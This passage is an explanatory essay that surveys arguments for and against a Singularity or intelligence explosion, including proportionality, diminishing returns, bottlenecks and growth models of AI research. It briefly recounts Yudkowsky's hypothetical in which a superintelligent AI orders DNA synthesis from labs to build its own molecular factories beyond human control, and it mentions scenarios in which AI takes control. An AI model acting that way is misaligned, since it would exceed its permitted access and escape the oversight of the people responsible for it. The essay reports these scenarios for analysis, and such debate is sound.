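# Critiques of Singularity forecasts, and who takes part in the debate on transformative AI

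## What do Singularity forecasts claim, and where do they come from?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which AI becomes able to improve AI, humans lose control of its progress, and the world changes in ways no one can predict. Most forecasts of it are based on an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to build better AI, which does the same in turn, until capabilities accelerate sharply on their own. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is a broader term for any AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not an intelligence explosion produced it.

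### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The passage that matters most for later writers, which Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes at length, breaks into these steps:

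1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it, and could design machines better still.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
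5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also assumed that somebody would build the first machine, and thought this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century.

Given the definition, the argument is fairly secure through step 3, but step 4 needs more support. Each machine could design a better successor, with every gain smaller than the last. If the first successor is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on without end, the total improvement is about 21 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), objects to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. It argues that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs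 short of something essential.

### From Good to Bostrom

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces parts of the idea to before 1965. In 1951, Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and eventually take control, and Good published an earlier version of the idea in 1959.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the Singularity its name. John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He also argued that events past the Singularity would be unpredictable because "our models must be discarded". He allowed for routes other than AI, such as brain-computer interfaces and biological enhancement of the human mind, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005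 or after 2030. Vinge's essay also describes how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress might level off well short of the brain's computing power, and runaway growth in intelligence would never start.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of the Singularity on extrapolating technological trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year, and that the overall trend is predictable even though single projects are not. From this he predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and a Singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, did not see why a factor of a billion should mark the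 Singularity, or why the changes Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In a post for the institute (2007), he sorted Singularity thinking into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curve in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that research by these AIs will not change the curve, which contradicts Good, and that people can forecast what such minds will do, which contradicts Vinge. A long run of smooth exponential progress therefore supports Kurzweil's method but is weak evidence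 for or against Good's explosion.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) then restated Good's step 4 as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains from the intelligence it invests in improving itself. If returns are below a critical level, the process fizzles out. If they are slightly above it, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy, and if they are far above it, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argued for the third outcome but gave no year, and listed its timing among the things we probably cannot know.

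Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea to a much wider readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reproduces a passage from the book in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself, and the process "might continue long enough" to end in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom writes "might" where Good wrote "unquestionably", and he gives no date in the passage. Good's deadline has passed, and Vinge's window closes in 2030.

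### Four claims under one word

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in the same breath described a smooth exponential with no decisive tipping point. Vinge would hardly have recognised the description. People can use the word this loosely because it covers at least four separate claims:

1. Automation: AI will do most of the work of AI research.
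2. Acceleration: the resulting feedback will make AI progress speed up by itself.
3. Superintelligence: the acceleration will be fast enough, and last long enough, to produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
4. Transformation: the world outside the laboratory will then change at once.

One can accept that AI will automate research and still deny that progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. They call acceleration self-sustaining only when AI capabilities improve faster and faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder, or if its AI researchers had to wait for chips to run experiments on. Forethought's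 *Three types of intelligence explosion*, however, describes a case in which software improvements alone are too weak to cause runaway progress, but are enough when combined with AI-driven improvements in chip technology, or in both chip technology and chip production.

Acceleration does not guarantee superintelligence soon, because the pace of growth depends on the delay between rounds of feedback as well as on the strength of the feedback. Yudkowsky's own example, the first nuclear reactor, illustrates this. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same figure on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the delay is the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, and it is far shorter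 for training a new model than for building a chip factory. The feedback can also weaken as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration would probably hit bottlenecks at some point, and that AI might improve quickly at narrow, easily checked tasks such as optimising code while broader abilities lag.

Even people who expect rapid progress in the laboratory disagree about whether superintelligence would suddenly transform the world. In Yudkowsky's 2013 explosion scenario, a clever enough AI gets around slow physical processes. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some with a turnaround of seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to start building its own molecular factories. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, a company that takes the prospect of self-improving AI very seriously, argues that more intelligence cannot reveal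 what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, so for most people such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change.

A forecaster who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the previous one holds, should give the whole chain only about 25%. It therefore matters which claim a piece of evidence supports. But the chain's low probability is not a general argument against transformative AI, because AI could bring great change without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which an economy staffed by computer emulations of human brains doubles in size within months, though no mind in it is smarter than an existing human. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI capabilities stopped improving at their mid-2026 level.

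### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Yudkowsky's early writing described a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. Most current discussion is about a less tidy process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. The loop's defining feature is that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

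Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of advanced AI systems, found three views on how strong the loop must be to deserve the name. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

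Three such speakers could look at the same laboratory in late 2026, agree on every fact, and still reach different conclusions. One could say that recursive self-improvement began long ago, since engineers have used software to build better software for decades. Another could call it unproven, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is strengthening but still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The third could repeat Anthropic's own verdict, "We are not there yet". Full autonomy and super-exponential growth can also occur separately. Fully autonomous research could meet diminishing returns and slow down, while a laboratory with people still in charge could speed up year after year.

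The same writer may use more than one sense. Cunningham quotes Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become steadily more productive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. That is a forecast of automation and includes no probability for an intelligence explosion.

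The simplest remedy is to use "recursive self-improvement" for feedback of any strength and then state the strength. "Intelligence explosion" also needs care. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which other authors call a mathematical singularity. Certain growth models have this feature. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. People can expect an explosion in the ordinary sense, where capabilities accelerate very sharply before some limit stops them, without believing in a literal infinity.

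### Why the question is no longer hypothetical

For most of its history, the Singularity debate was about machines that did not exist. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. These figures measure activity, and Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. People at both companies still choose what to work on. Even so, a good part of the automation claim has come true, and much of the dispute is now about whether acceleration will follow.

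### The communities in the debate

Four overlapping communities often come up in this debate. One is the AI safety community, the people and organisations that work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it. Its members work in AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes. Many take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they also have many worries that don't depend on one.

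The AI ethics community works mainly on harms AI causes now, including discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many of its members distrust Singularity forecasts and think they distract from those harms.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It emerged around 2010 with a strong interest in global poverty. Its donors have since funded much of the work on AI as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

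The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to discuss how to reason well. The community was concerned about AI risk from early on, and many people in AI safety came to the subject through it. But Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had all published their forecasts before LessWrong opened.

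## What are the philosophical arguments against an intelligence explosion?

Most philosophical critics of the intelligence explosion accept that machines could surpass people, but doubt that each such machine would design a better one at an ever faster pace. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

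### The proportionality premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
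3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only if nothing stops capable designers from using their abilities. A nuclear war could stop them, and so could a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers considers such a decision the most likely way for the explosion to fail.

The third premise, Good's explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and can design a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If every successor can do the same, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains keep shrinking, the explosion may never happen.

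Chalmers's argument works even if the thesis holds for only one type of AI system and for only a hundred or so rounds. The thesis also doesn't have to be about general intelligence. Programming ability might amplify itself and raise other abilities that correlate with it. If an ability doesn't correlate with programming, as may be true of the ability to make peace, programming ability could explode without improving it.

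The proportionality premise received surprisingly little attention at first. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his original article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it. A teacher in a Berkeley audience had addressed it more directly with a parody, which defined a superteacher as a teacher who surpasses all existing ones. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. Chalmers thought a defender of I. J. Good's argument could argue that AI design is different, but agreed that the comparison deserved thought.

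### Being intelligent and becoming more intelligent

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but still thought an intelligence explosion was improbable. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against one. Among the strongest, in Walsh's view, is that the usual story confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A program can learn to recognise speech without learning anything about how to improve learning algorithms. Walsh wrote that deep learning had not improved itself, and that human researchers had worked hard for every advance. People, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general.

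The distinction is sound, but AI research is also a task, and AI systems have begun to do it. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster method of matrix multiplication, helped write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. Walsh's evidence is therefore out of date. For an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would still have to be better at AI research in particular, and by enough to keep the process going.

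Walsh also borrows Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. Chalmers agrees that speed and intelligence are different. But the explosion would start from a capable researcher, and making a researcher faster matters a great deal. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

Walsh also questions the assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point. Its defenders say that humans are special because we can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to build a machine clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. This is a fair criticism of Good's argument, but it has less force against current forecasts, most of which put the threshold at the ability to automate AI research, whatever level of general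 intelligence that takes.

Walsh's remaining arguments concern diminishing returns and limits. Improvements may get smaller, or the problems may get harder faster than the AI gets better. Intelligence itself may also have a limit, just as people seem unable to maintain more than 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh admits that human intelligence need not be close to that limit, but sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. He also argues that some problems are so complex that even exponential gains in computing power barely help.

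Chalmers finds it hard to believe that evolution happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence. When another critic appealed to the theoretical limits of computation, Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all fall within the same computational class and still differ enormously. Complexity theory alone therefore doesn't establish how far intelligence could rise above Einstein's. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks there may be little room for improvement. In a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which at some point brings only marginal gains. The comparison suits a bounded quantity, but it doesn't show how close humans already are to the limit.

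### Minds that depend on their surroundings

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had made a broader attack in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted much of it and replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence is not a quantity inside a brain that a designer can turn up. A human brain is specialised in being human, and might not survive long in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Most of our problem-solving ability is outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so he concludes that civilisation will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one by itself.

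Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. For a coin with an unknown bias, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads in a row, it gives tails a chance of one in six. The rule isn't tuned to a particular coin, yet it soon does well with almost any bias, which makes it more general than a rule that always puts the chance at 73 percent. Humans are more general still, and can do things octopuses can't, such as walk on the Moon.

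Yudkowsky also thinks that differences between people are poor evidence of what other designs could achieve, because all human brains are built to nearly the same plan. The smartest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no primate could. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that one system can't overtake what a civilisation has learned. It taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed all human players in three days. It is weaker evidence about AI research, since Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and games that take very little computation to play, while testing an idea for a better AI may take an expensive training run.

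The two also disagreed about history. Chollet held that self-improving systems such as science make only linear progress in practice, because bottlenecks and counter-reactions hold them back. Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP, which has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear and blamed bureaucracy. GDP is a good counterexample to the claim that nothing in the real world compounds, but exponential growth does not have to be explosive. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that earns 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich.

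In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) compares Good's argument to St. Anselm's proof of the existence of God. Anselm defined God as the greatest being we can imagine and inferred that such a being must exist, and critics object that nobody can define a thing into existence. The comparison fits the quick version of Good's argument better than it fits Chalmers's version, because Chalmers argues separately, from brain emulation and from evolution, that human-level AI is possible.

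Chiang's other argument is harder to answer. Chiang asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in humans, using IQ as a convenient single measure. A very intelligent person would have to find out how to make someone more intelligent, who would then do the same for the next person. Nothing like this has happened, although there have been plenty of very intelligent people. Human self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation. *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay in reply, mostly accepts this but objects that there is "more than one way to Rome".

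In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. People today can build computers mainly because they inherited more techne than their ancestors did.

The argument that cultures improve themselves and individuals don't is a serious problem for the old picture of a lone program that rewrites itself in a basement. It is a smaller problem for the picture of an AI company in which many copies of a model work alongside engineers, with access to the same code, tools and records. Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether the improver is one agent or a hundred. A company can also duplicate a trained model with everything it has learned, while every human child has to start learning from scratch. If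 the argument is right, the next question is how fast a culture made up largely of AI systems could improve itself.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumptions about growth.

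The hypothesis requires growth that keeps accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Early acceleration also doesn't guarantee that growth will keep accelerating. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in the projections Thorstad cites, the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

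Thorstad then gives five reasons to expect AI to slow down too. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Long periods of such fast growth are so unusual that the hypothesis starts with a low probability, and a few suggestive considerations can't raise it much. How low that probability starts, however, depends on what the growth is compared with. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and the economy had risen substantially over the past million years.

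Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers' research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and they kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, by hugely increasing research staff and spending. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Many defenders of an intelligence explosion accept that research gets harder and include this in their models, so the dispute is about whether the supply of AI researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

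The third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest is sped up. Thorstad expects some part of AI development to limit progress in the same way, perhaps mining, building chip factories or generating power. But Ord points out that AI progress at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of advances into every year, and would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if none occurred.

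Physical constraints are another argument against an intelligence explosion. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers conceded that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but thought that there would be enough energy for many generations of AI+, and that these systems would find more. Thorstad replies in effect that even when a limit can be overcome, overcoming it takes time.

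The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware that supports it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every field, computing power had increased exponentially and performance only linearly. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power.

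### Why Thorstad rejects Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Chalmers supported proportionality by observing that Turing's design ability was only fairly slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, and Turing's machines could not design anything.

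Thorstad is a little hard on Chalmers, who called the case prima facie and allowed for a version of the thesis with a finite number of rounds. But if each round gains 10 percent, even that version needs dozens of successful rounds in a row, and the example of Turing is almost no evidence about whether the fortieth would succeed.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. It starts from an equation:

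rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. An explosion needs high optimisation power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period.

Thorstad finds five suggestions in Bostrom for why recalcitrance might stay low. Three describe plausible improvements: engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a brain, train an AI on far more text, or run it on better hardware. None of these would obviously be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence. The other two are that a single software insight might be all that is missing, and that an AI might pass a threshold in general reasoning and then turn to improving itself. Thorstad says these two merely restate the hope that an explosion will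 happen.

Suppose that the AI does the design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = cI, where c is a constant, and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt = cI², and intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. He justifies this assumption by arguing that computing capacity had been doubling about every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling in this way. But effort was not constant. Because of the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, a doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, which is enough to defeat the appeal to Moore's law. Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence did not double along with hardware, is less secure.

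Thorstad argues that without a singularity in prospect, people have less reason to pay for freezing their brains in the hope of being uploaded, and it is less urgent to make AI companies promise to share enormous profits. The best-known argument for existential risk from AI, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, also loses its premise that one system will become superintelligent before anyone can respond. Thorstad recognises that newer arguments for existential risk don't depend on an explosion, but they have to show how AI that improves more slowly could gain control despite competitors and human countermeasures, how it could do permanent damage on an existential scale, and why work on the danger can't wait until people know more.

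### Linear or exponential?

Ord's paper does not address Thorstad by name, but it exposes a weakness in the fifth reason. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which measure strength on a logarithmic scale. In the Elo model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, ignoring draws, these odds equal 10^(rating gap/400), so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1.

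If a chess program starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 400 Elo points in each of the next two decades, its rating rises linearly, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, from 1 to 1, to 10 to 1, to 100 to 1. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess makes one better than the other.

Part of Thorstad's claim could still hold after the change of scale. Doubling computing power doubles playing strength only if it adds about 120 points, because 10 to the power of 120/400 is about 2. If it adds fewer, strength grows more slowly than computing power, but still exponentially as long as computing power grows exponentially and each doubling adds the same number of points. Linear growth in ratings therefore doesn't imply linear growth in ability for chess and Go.

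The same problem affects scores that have a maximum. A system that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent correct gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes. Thorstad challenged defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, is now an obvious candidate. Ord warns against reading too much into it, since even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested.

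The choice of scale undermines the forecasters' claims just as much. Walsh noted that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers admitted that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, so he limited it to measures that fit our intuitions. But we can intuitively rank a mouse, a child and Einstein without knowing how many times more intelligent one is than another. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance has the same defect. If constant effort keeps doubling capacity, recalcitrance falls when we measure capacity itself but stays constant when we measure its logarithm.

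If a measure of intelligence goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm, so the choice between the two scales does not affect whether there is a mathematical singularity, though it can affect whether growth before that date is faster than exponential. A forecast that AI will be "a thousand times more intelligent" therefore means little until the forecaster says what such a system could do, or how quickly it could build its successor.

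### Objections that AI has overtaken

Many early objections were claims about what machines couldn't do. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a catalogue posted on LessWrong by March 2012, includes the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. In the comments, one reader noted that no software could prove anything like Fermat's Last Theorem, and another listed automatic bug fixing among the milestones on the way to general AI. AI systems now fix bugs routinely, and in 2026 they settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Lucas's argument was never a good guide to what machines would achieve, though it may still interest philosophers of mind.

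In 2017, Chollet said that all existing AI was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". This was a reasonable claim at the time, but it is now false because the same model can write software, prove theorems and help design proteins. This removes some of the evidence for Chollet's view, but it doesn't refute the point that an AI company's progress depends on chips, data and people outside the model.

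Other old objections have held up better. The neuroscientist and inventor Jeff Hawkins, also in the 2012 catalogue, argued that a machine's intelligence would never increase exponentially in a short time, because intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time. "Never" was too strong, but the same delay is central to Ord's paper, since one round of improvement in AI may still take months or years. The objections based on diminishing returns and bottlenecks have also held up. They don't depend on any task being beyond AI, so another impressive feat won't refute them. Refuting them would take evidence that each generation of AI shortens or strengthens the next round of research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further improvements.

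## Does each improvement in AI make the next one easier or harder?

Each improvement in AI makes the next one easier in one way and harder in another. A company with better AI can get more research done, but researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. AI progress speeds up by itself only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. Economists express this balance as a single number.

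### The growth equation

The simplest model of recursive self-improvement is:

rate of progress = k × A^r

A is the level of AI, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the returns parameter, which measures how strongly the present level of AI speeds up further progress. When A doubles, the rate of progress becomes 2^r times as high. But the next doubling also requires twice as large an increase in A, for example from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 2. It therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the one before.

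Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 42 months | 242 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. At r = 1, growth is exponential. At r = 0.8, A never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into about 93 months. The model reaches a mathematical singularity at that point, less than two years after the tenth doubling.

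The three cases look similar early on. The first three doublings take a total of 32 months in one case, 36 in another and 42 in the third, so anyone estimating A from noisy benchmarks could easily mistake one case for another.

Fast progress isn't evidence of a high r either. If k becomes twice as large, perhaps because a company hires better researchers, every doubling takes half as long, but the ratio of each doubling time to the last stays the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a reproduction number, like the one for infections. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. AI progress could be very fast without amplifying itself, or could start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate.

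### Why AI labour could raise r above 1

Most recent estimates of r start from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the rate of progress, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two parameters describe what makes research difficult:

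- λ (lambda) measures how far extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 50 percent more.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate about 29 percent lower each time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant, and the equation has the same form as the growth equation with r = 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find at all, r is below 1 and growth slows. The number of researchers then has to grow exponentially to keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate.

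AI changes this because better software can increase the number of researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The workforce is therefore L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

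If C stays constant, r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so ideas can get harder to find while progress still accelerates.

When λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 0.5 with a fixed human workforce. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take about 75 years. With AI researchers, r is 1.2, and the same ten doublings take less than six years, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. If β were 0.9 instead, r would be only 0.8 with AI researchers, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

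Human labour has had a weaker version of this feedback. Better technology supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which is how Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration in population growth. But a human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, while a company can copy an AI that does research as soon as it has a chip to run the copy on.

The model covers only the number of AI researchers, so it really describes a labour explosion, as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent. But it can be a lower bound only if large numbers of AI researchers can do the whole job and have enough chips for their experiments.

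### Are ideas getting harder to find?

λ and β are difficult to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. In Jones's model, when research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio by dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r = 1 + λ − β is above 1. Many papers also call the ratio r, although the two numbers are usually different, so "returns ratio" is a safer name for λ/β.

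The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a returns ratio of about 0.27. If AI research had the same ratio as the economy as a whole, replacing all human researchers with AI would not produce an explosion.

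Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed these data and found them surprisingly weak. Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data could separate λ from β only about as well as three independent observations. The researchers couldn't even rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). These data therefore don't show that more researchers make more discoveries, though people may have other good reasons to believe it. Erdil and colleagues think the result also strengthens an earlier criticism that the findings depend on how one counts research effort, especially for Moore's law. Thorstad's figure of an eighteen-fold fall in chip researchers' productivity comes from this kind of calculation, so it is less secure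 than it looks.

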